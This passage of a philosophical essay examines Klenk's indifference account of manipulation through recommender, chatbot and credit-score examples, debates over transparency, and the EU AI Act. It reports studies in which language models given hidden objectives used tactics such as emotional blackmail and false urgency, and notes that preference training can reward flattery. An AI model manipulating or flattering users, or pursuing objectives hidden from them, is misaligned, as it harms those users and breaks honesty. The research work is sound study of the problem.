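- In the design stage, they turn the results into technical requirements. They could train a model on people's judgements of which outputs are manipulative, but Klenk warns that people have a questionable record of spotting manipulation. Developers also need to monitor systems after release, because their behaviour can change.

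### A recommender with two videos

The 2024 paper also suggests a test, which is to compare what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this user in this situation. If the two differ, that may indicate indifference, and therefore manipulation.

Suppose a viewer with back pain opens a video app, and the recommender has to choose between two videos. In one, a man promises a secret cure. In the other, a physiotherapist explains which exercises help and why. The system predicts that the viewer will watch the cure video for 9 minutes and the physiotherapist's for 6, and it always picks the video with the longer predicted watch time. Suppose also that someone could rate from 0 to 10 how well each suggestion reveals the viewer's reasons, and gave the cure video a 2 and the physiotherapist's an 8.

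The system picks the cure video, whereas a system that aimed to reveal reasons would have picked the physiotherapist's. Because the choices differ, the 2024 test indicates manipulation.

Now suppose the physiotherapist is also a gifted entertainer, and the predicted watch time for that video is 11 minutes. Both aims favour the same video, so the 2024 test gives no sign of manipulation. But the system still selects by watch time alone, so it would choose the same video if the physiotherapist's rating fell from 8 to 0 and the prediction stayed at 11 minutes. This is manipulation by the 2021-22 test, because the influencer, here the system, would have used the same means even if they had revealed no reasons.

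The older test has the same gap here as it had with the Headspace messages. Suppose people watch the physiotherapist for 11 minutes only because the explanations are good, and would otherwise leave after 5. Without the good explanations, the system would have chosen the cure video, so the test no longer indicates manipulation.

A difference can also appear without indifference, since a system built to reveal reasons might misjudge the two videos and recommend the worse one. The ratings are the hardest part to supply in practice. Somebody would have to know the viewer's reasons and decide whether the relevant ones are reasons to watch the video or to try the exercises. The definition suggests reasons to watch, because watching is what the system aims at, but Klenk's own examples include reasons about what to buy and whom to vote for. With access to the system, it would be easier to check whether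 anything besides watch time affects its choices.

Klenk offers the 2024 test only as an initial idea, and it is best used that way. It can provide evidence, but finding no difference does not show that a system isn't manipulative.

### Is all generative AI manipulative?

Klenk worries that his view might imply that generative AI is *necessarily* manipulative, in which case calling it manipulative would not help distinguish legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. The problem arises partly because he compares these systems to Frankfurt's bullshitters. But indifference is only half of his definition, which also requires the influence to aim at an effect. A program that only predicted the next word of a text would have no such aim, so its influence on readers would not be manipulative.

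In early 2024, Klenk wrote that ChatGPT and similar applications could not yet adjust their output in pursuit of goals other than predicting text. This was already out of date, as the same paper describes work from 2022 in which researchers trained a language model further on people's rankings of its answers. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on people's preferences can inadvertently reward flattery and agreement. Companies that deploy a chatbot can also give it goals through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually doesn't see.

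Klenk's 2020 argument that software deals only in correlations, and therefore can't grasp reasons, has aged similarly. A current chatbot can give reasons for and against changing jobs and adapt them to the user's circumstances, whether or not this amounts to grasping them. By 2022, in a note to the injustice chapter, Klenk was no longer sure whether the lack of agency makes machines manipulative or means they can't be manipulative at all.

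The worry about manipulation has become more serious because chatbots now have goals in the functional sense, but they need not all be manipulative. Revealing reasons is plausibly part of the function of a chatbot's answers if developers reward the model for explaining both sides of a decision, but not if they reward it for whatever keeps people talking.

This reply works only if we judge the chatbot's answers by their function, not by the company's ultimate purpose. If the company wants good explanations because they bring in subscribers, revealing reasons is just a means to an end, as it was for Gorin's politician. On a strict version of the indifference view, nearly every commercial chatbot would then be manipulative, however informative.

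### Measuring manipulation in 2026

Klenk also doubts that anyone can identify manipulation from a text alone. "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of a fair conversation, depending on why the speaker says it. Researchers have nevertheless built benchmarks and tools that classify chatbot output by tactic.

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a product, planning a career or looking for emotional support. GPT-4o played the user, and each conversation lasted four turns. The tested model received an objective hidden from the user and wrote a private "thought" before each reply. GPT-4o also scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, including emotional blackmail, false urgency and faked authority.

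The four models that averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150 were Gemini-3.1-pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. The simulated user tended to resist less when scores were higher (a correlation of about -0.89). But Yue and colleagues calculated this correlation from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and a simulated user may not react as a person would.

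The benchmark partly meets Klenk's objection, because the judge reads the model's thoughts as well as its replies. But these thoughts are text that the model produces on request, and they may not explain why it replied as it did.

Another experiment supports Klenk more directly. Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objective, complete information and the user's autonomy first. Its scores for encouraging dependency and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but those for "tactical deception" and "obfuscation" rose. They suggest the increases may reflect more cautious wording rather than clearly harmful manipulation. If so, the labels are being applied to a style of writing that can have innocent causes.

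The experiment also comes close to Klenk's 2024 test, because it compares a model's usual behaviour with its behaviour under an instruction similar to "aim to reveal reasons". DeepSeek-V3.2's behaviour changed considerably. With GPT-5.4, the simulated user's resistance hardly changed, either under this instruction or when the model had to push for a particular outcome. The GPT-5.4 result is encouraging, but as the second version of the video example shows, it doesn't prove that an aim of revealing reasons explains what the model writes.

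Labelling a chatbot's tactics can help people even if the labels don't define manipulation. Smith and colleagues built an interface that marks tactics in a chatbot's replies and names the hidden incentives they may serve. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the labels shifted their beliefs 78% less towards that objective than those who didn't. The researchers knew the objective existed because they had supplied it. With an ordinary chatbot, users can't tell from a label such as "flattery" whether the model learned to flatter them because flattery works, or whether they had done something well.

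## The dispute over algorithmic transparency and the turn to deliberative care (2022-2026)

Algorithmic transparency is a more general remedy than labelling a chatbot's tactics. It means disclosing what goes into an automated decision and how the system reaches it. If manipulation were always hidden, more transparency should reduce it. Between 2022 and 2024, Hao Wang, Ulrik Franke and Klenk debated in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* whether transparency can itself be manipulative.

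### The FICO score

Hao Wang began the debate with *Transparency as Manipulation* (2022), which draws on Michel Foucault's work on how institutions discipline people. Wang's main example is the FICO credit score, which over 90% of US lenders use. Anyone can find out what kinds of data go into the score, where the data come from, and that paying bills on time improves it.

Wang thinks that borrowers who receive this information adapt to the published criteria, gradually come to see them as natural and necessary, and stop asking whether the system is arbitrary or unfair. Wang calls this the "objectification" of norms. It benefits lenders, who can charge well-disciplined borrowers higher interest at a lower risk of default. Wang adopts the vulnerability view from Susser and colleagues and concludes that powerful organisations can manipulate people by being transparent.

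Franke replied in the same year that someone could accept Wang's description and still not think the situation bad. He borrowed the philosopher Robert Nozick's test of whether you would still want to do something if you knew what caused you to want it. Suppose you use your credit card freely because the published criteria make some extra debt look harmless. When you learn that lenders profit from the interest, you may decide to pay cash. But if the criteria have led you to pay your bills on time, you may be happy to continue, since lending would collapse if nobody did. Franke concluded that people have reason to care about such influence to the extent that their own choices fail the test. He added that nobody can reflect on every habit.

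In a 2023 reply, Wang argued that manipulation is a political matter as well as a personal one. People needn't examine everything they do, but democracy requires that they be able to reflect when they want to, so society has a duty to build algorithmic systems that protect this ability. Wang added that slavery was immoral and society had to abolish it, even if some slaves were happy.

The comparison with slavery shows that contentment doesn't make an unjust system just. But we already know that slavery was unjust, whereas Franke was asking whether transparency about credit scores is wrong at all. Wang answers that manipulation is inherently immoral because it exploits people's vulnerabilities, typically for the manipulator's benefit. That answers Franke only if publishing the FICO criteria exploits a vulnerability.

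### Klenk's objections to the vulnerability view

In his 2023 paper, Klenk argues that it doesn't. He considers two things Wang might mean. One is that getting people to see norms as objective itself exploits a vulnerability. Klenk replies that following norms is a normal and probably useful human trait, and that if it counts as a vulnerability, it is unclear why sociability doesn't. He also points out that accepting norms uncritically has costs, such as false beliefs, whether or not one side has more power, although Wang puts great weight on power.

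This reply overlooks that normal, useful traits can be exploited, as confidence tricksters exploit kindness. A trait that is harmless in most situations can become a vulnerability when someone is in a position to take advantage of it, which would explain why Wang emphasises power.

Wang might instead mean that transparency *leads* to exploitation, because people who see the system as objective don't challenge it and so remain stuck in it. Klenk answers that if the system is unfair, the problem is the system and not accurate information about it. He argues that borrowers who don't challenge it miss a possible improvement but are no worse off than before, so transparency hasn't led to their exploitation, which he thinks requires harm. He adds that there is no evidence that borrowers would have got rid of the system if they had known less about it.

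The lack of evidence is a serious problem for Wang. The argument about harm is less convincing, because an employer who pays a desperate worker a pittance may be exploiting that worker even if the job is better than none.

Klenk also argues that exploiting a vulnerability isn't enough for manipulation. A manager might openly threaten an employee with dire professional consequences for refusing an inappropriate request. This exploits the employee's dependence, but Susser and colleagues wouldn't call it manipulation, because nothing is hidden. For them, exploiting vulnerabilities is a *means* of hidden influence. Klenk compares it to physical force, which the police sometimes use, though we can't tell from the use of force whether someone is doing police work. Wang seems to drop the requirement that manipulation be hidden, so needs another way to exclude the manager's threat.

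*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024), a legal account, gives vulnerability a smaller role. It counts an influence as manipulative if it targets someone and the influencer either intends part of it to stay hidden or disregards whether it does. How manipulative the influence is depends on how likely it is to exploit the target's vulnerabilities. This avoids the problem of the manager, but it does not help Wang, who thinks manipulation can happen in the open, and it conflicts with the examples of open guilt trips.

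### Text or video

Klenk nevertheless agrees with Wang that transparency can be manipulative, and argues that the indifference view explains why. On this view, transparency is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons does not explain how an organisation informs people.

Suppose an organisation decides to explain its algorithm because it believes this is right. It can publish a text or a short video. If it chooses the video because it thinks people will learn more from it, it isn't manipulating anyone. But if it chooses the video to win favour with users and transparency researchers, its influence is manipulative, even though its motive for being transparent was good.

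In the same way, the information about FICO may be a sincere attempt to help people who want to know how to get a good score. Or it may be there just to make them think the FICO algorithm is good, in which case it is manipulative.

This supports only a weak form of Wang's conclusion. Klenk shows that transparency about credit scores *could* be manipulative, but he offers no evidence about why anyone published the information. He also defines the manipulation differently. Wang objects to the effect on borrowers, who come to accept the lenders' norms without question. Klenk treats this as at most a consequence of manipulation, and on his account a sincere explanation with the same effect wouldn't be manipulative.

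Some of the motives that Klenk lists don't fit his definition well either. He says that firms may publish information just to comply with regulations, or because a software library includes a transparency feature. Compliance is probably a common motive, since Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, liken the relationship between lawmakers who demand transparency and platforms that resist it to an endless tug of war. But a firm that publishes a page only to satisfy a regulator may not care whether any user reads it. The firm then isn't trying to influence users, and Klenk's definition requires an influence that aims at an effect, so the page may be useless without being manipulative.

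### The narrow reading

In the video example, whether the influence is manipulative depends only on the organisation's motives. Klenk calls this the narrow reading of the indifference view, on which only facts about the influencer matter. On a wider reading, facts about the target would also count.

The narrow reading has an awkward consequence. Imagine that a bank sincerely tries to explain its credit scores in a video, but the video confuses customers. A rival bank commissions a video only to look modern, and it happens to be so clear that customers learn how to improve their scores. On the narrow reading, only the rival bank acted manipulatively, even though its customers were the ones who ended up better informed.

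Klenk accepts this and points out that we talk about deception in a similar way, since a deceiver can accidentally make people believe the truth. Suppose someone tries to send a traveller the wrong way but misreads the map and gives the correct directions. That person still acts deceitfully, whereas someone who gives wrong directions by mistake does not.

The analogy works for manipulative action, but we wouldn't say that the traveller *was deceived*, and it seems equally odd to say that the well-informed customers were manipulated. Klenk can agree, because he treats manipulated behaviour as separate from manipulative action.

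He also accepts that facts about the target can affect how bad manipulation is. In a world of all-knowing, perfectly rational beings, indifference to revealing reasons would do no damage, because everyone would see their reasons anyway. Real people are vulnerable, so manipulation can harm them. Influencers' beliefs about their audience matter too, because no one can try to reveal reasons to people without some idea of what those people will understand.

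### Mixed motives

Organisations, like people, usually have several motives at once. Klenk's example is a manager who wants to show an employee the reasons for something, do her duty and finish work for the day. In a footnote, he tentatively suggests that revealing reasons need not be the main motive, but that it must be one cause of the influencer's choice of means, and robust enough that they would have made the same choice in a range of other circumstances.

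Suppose a bank chooses a clear video both because it is informative and because customers like it. Its motive to inform people isn't robust if it would switch to a vague but flattering video as soon as that became slightly more popular, but is more robust if it would accept some loss of popularity to keep the clear one.

This is probably the best version of the test. It counts Gorin's politician as manipulative if she would replace her arguments with slogans whenever slogans won more votes, and it doesn't require influencers to care only about revealing reasons. But Klenk doesn't say how wide the range of circumstances has to be. A bank might give up a little popularity for clarity, but not much, so either manipulation comes in degrees or the definition needs a cut-off.

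It is also unclear whose motives count in a company. The engineers may want to inform customers while the marketing department wants to impress them, and philosophers disagree about whether a company has intentions of its own. Klenk suggests using the functional reading, on which we ask what the explanation is there to do. He admits that this doesn't fully answer the question, which remains open if each department had a different purpose for the same video.

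Klenk advises regulators to encourage robust motives and to look at which of the available means a firm chose. A firm that had a clear explanation ready but published an obscure one would have to justify that choice.

### Noggle and other critics

Noggle discusses Klenk's view in the March 2026 revision of his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He groups it with the work of Marcia Baron, who describes manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in trying to influence others. Noggle doubts that Baron's description is enough to define manipulation, because it may also apply to coercion and to someone who keeps offering unwelcome but rational arguments. He suggests that combining it with Klenk's view might produce a more specific account.

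Noggle also sees a similarity between Klenk's account and the trickery view. According to Noggle, Klenk's manipulator is negligent about whether the influence tricks people into changing their minds for a bad reason or for no reason. In his manuscript on interpersonal manipulation, Klenk objects that the trickery view treats such errors as the manipulator's aim when they are only a side effect. Noggle's description of negligence is compatible with this objection.

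But Noggle and Klenk still disagree about the rival bank with the clear video. Noggle argued in 2025 that manipulation works by inducing a mistake and is bad because mistakes are bad. The customers made no mistake, so on this view they weren't manipulated, whereas Klenk holds that the bank acted manipulatively. Noggle's answer is easier to accept, because the customers seem to have nothing to complain about, but Klenk's is more useful for judging the bank, which would have been just as content with a misleading video.

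Other philosophers disagree about how much intention manipulation requires. According to Noggle's entry, Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it, which is close to Klenk's position. Massimo Renzo requires more. He thinks manipulators must intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, which neither bank in the example does.

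In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) treats this requirement as a reason to stop analysing online influence as manipulation. Graff argues that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which nobody can identify in many cases where algorithms select content, and proposes focusing on risks to users' autonomy instead. Klenk uses the functional reading to avoid this problem, but as long as the narrow reading is about motives, Graff's objection applies wherever nobody had the relevant motive. An account based on autonomy is also difficult because, as Klenk and Hancock argued, researchers would have to find out whether a given influence really reduces autonomy.

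### Does the view invite overreach?

Franke returned to the debate in *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024), this time objecting to Klenk. He used Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which is freedom from external constraints, and positive liberty, which is living in accordance with one's "higher self". Klenk illustrates the distinction with an image from Ian Carter, in which negative liberty depends on how many doors are open to you and positive liberty on why you go through them.

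Berlin warned that promoting positive liberty is risky. It is easier to see that someone has locked a door than to know what a person's higher self would want, and authorities can impose their own aims by claiming to know this. Franke argued that Klenk's view carries some of this risk because, on his view, avoiding manipulation requires trying to improve people's decision-making, which increases their positive liberty.

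Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, replies that revealing reasons has more to do with negative liberty. "The output of the algorithm determines your credit rating" is accurate but useless to someone who doesn't know what a credit rating is. Good information has to suit the person receiving it, and people need to know what their options are before those options are available to them in any useful sense.

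This stretches negative liberty quite far. Nobody constrains a borrower who fails to understand a leaflet. If freedom from constraint includes understanding one's options, it begins to resemble the positive liberty that worried Berlin.

Klenk's other main reply is better. He argues that even if his view promotes positive liberty, it concerns *how* people form their beliefs and desires and doesn't prescribe what they should believe or want. The narrow reading supports this reply, though Klenk doesn't say so. An official who asks whether a bank tried to inform its customers doesn't need to know what those customers' higher selves would choose. The official still needs some idea of what counts as a reason for them, so the narrow reading reduces the risk without removing it.

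Klenk also repeats that manipulation need not be wrong, so anyone who wants to ban it needs a further ethical argument. But in the same reply he calls manipulation "a morally dubious form of social influence", and regulators are unlikely to hear the word as neutral. He also says that Franke's worry would apply to AI ethics in general, where people disagree about how to interpret values such as autonomy and justice. Even if that is true, it doesn't make the worry less serious.

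### Deliberative care

Klenk ends the reply by asking whether the distinction between the two liberties points to something more basic. If people were solitary, leaving them alone might be enough. But people depend on each other to know which options are open to them, so they may owe each other more than accurate information and non-interference.

This idea is central to Klenk's current project, CareNow. The European Research Council awarded him a five-year grant of €1.5 million for it, according to TU Delft's *Michael Klenk and Giacomo Marangoni receive ERC Starting Grant* (2024). The project's description in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, criticises current theories of manipulation for assuming that people reason alone, when they rely on others and on technology to reason well. They therefore need protection both from malicious interference and from neglect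 of the conditions that make good reasoning possible.

Klenk's term for looking after these conditions is deliberative care. His group at the University of Technology Nuremberg writes in the university's *Practical Philosophy* that responsible influence requires "safeguarding the conditions under which people can think and decide well". Wang had made a similar point in 2023 about society's duty to protect people's capacity to deliberate, which Klenk praised in his paper on transparency.

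The credit score example shows what deliberative care could add to the indifference view. If every lender sincerely tries to explain its scoring, then on the narrow reading no lender is acting manipulatively, even if borrowers have no independent advice and no way to compare lenders. Someone concerned with deliberative care could still object that nobody has maintained the conditions borrowers need to make a good decision. This objection doesn't depend on any individual or company having a bad motive, so the idea suits platforms and institutions.

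It isn't clear whether a lack of deliberative care is supposed to *be* manipulation or to explain why manipulation is wrong. CORDIS refers to "redefining manipulation through the lens of deliberative care", while UTN's *ERC Starting Grant ‚CareNow!‘* says that the concept will explain when influence becomes ethically problematic. If neglecting the conditions of good reasoning were enough for manipulation, a government that closed public libraries to save money might be manipulating its citizens, and the new theory would be even broader than the old one. Klenk could avoid this result by using deliberative care only to explain why manipulation is wrong, but he would still need a definition of manipulation that covers social systems.

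The project runs from 2026 to 2031. According to its descriptions, it aims to produce a new definition of manipulation, an account of when manipulation is wrong, and experiments on how people judge influence. The arguments published so far come from Klenk's earlier papers.

### What ordinary people count as manipulation

Psychologists have already studied some ordinary beliefs about manipulation. For *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, Osman and Bechlivanidis asked 961 people of 46 nationalities in 27 countries to describe a time when they suspected someone had manipulated them unconsciously. Participants then rated the experience on measures such as how aware they had been of the manipulation, how well it had worked and how much free choice they had kept.

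Marketing was the most common setting (45% of participants), followed by research and the media (11% each), politics (3%) and therapy (2%). Whatever the setting, people believed they had kept some free choice. Age, education, politics and country of residence didn't reliably predict most of the ratings.

The belief that manipulated people keep some free choice fits the common philosophical view that they still act voluntarily. But the study can't be used to choose between Klenk's view and the hidden-influence view, because Osman and Bechlivanidis asked only about *unconscious* manipulation. They also measured what people suspected, not what advertisers or researchers did to them. To test the indifference view, an experimenter could show everyone the same clear video and vary only the bank's reason for choosing it. If people called the video manipulative when the bank merely wanted to look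 modern, that would support the narrow reading.

### The EU AI Act

Klenk also hopes to influence the law. CORDIS lists the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, as a possible application of CareNow. According to Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, the Act bans manipulative and deceptive AI systems that cause significant harm. The indifference view doesn't require harm, so a system could be manipulative by Klenk's definition and still be legal under the Act. His definition is so broad that a law based on it would need a further condition such as significant harm.

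Krook thinks the Act leaves an important gap. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook doubts it will prevent a therapy chatbot from harming a user by reinforcing their low mood over weeks or months, in conversations that each seem insignificant. Telling users they are talking to an AI may not help, because they can become attached to it anyway, and there is some evidence that such labels increase trust.

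Deliberative care could be useful in such cases. Krook worries particularly about people who have only a chatbot to advise them. Their isolation makes bad advice more dangerous, and a theory based only on the chatbot's aims leaves it out. But a law based on deliberative care would have to specify who is responsible for that isolation, and the company that built the chatbot may have had nothing to do with it.
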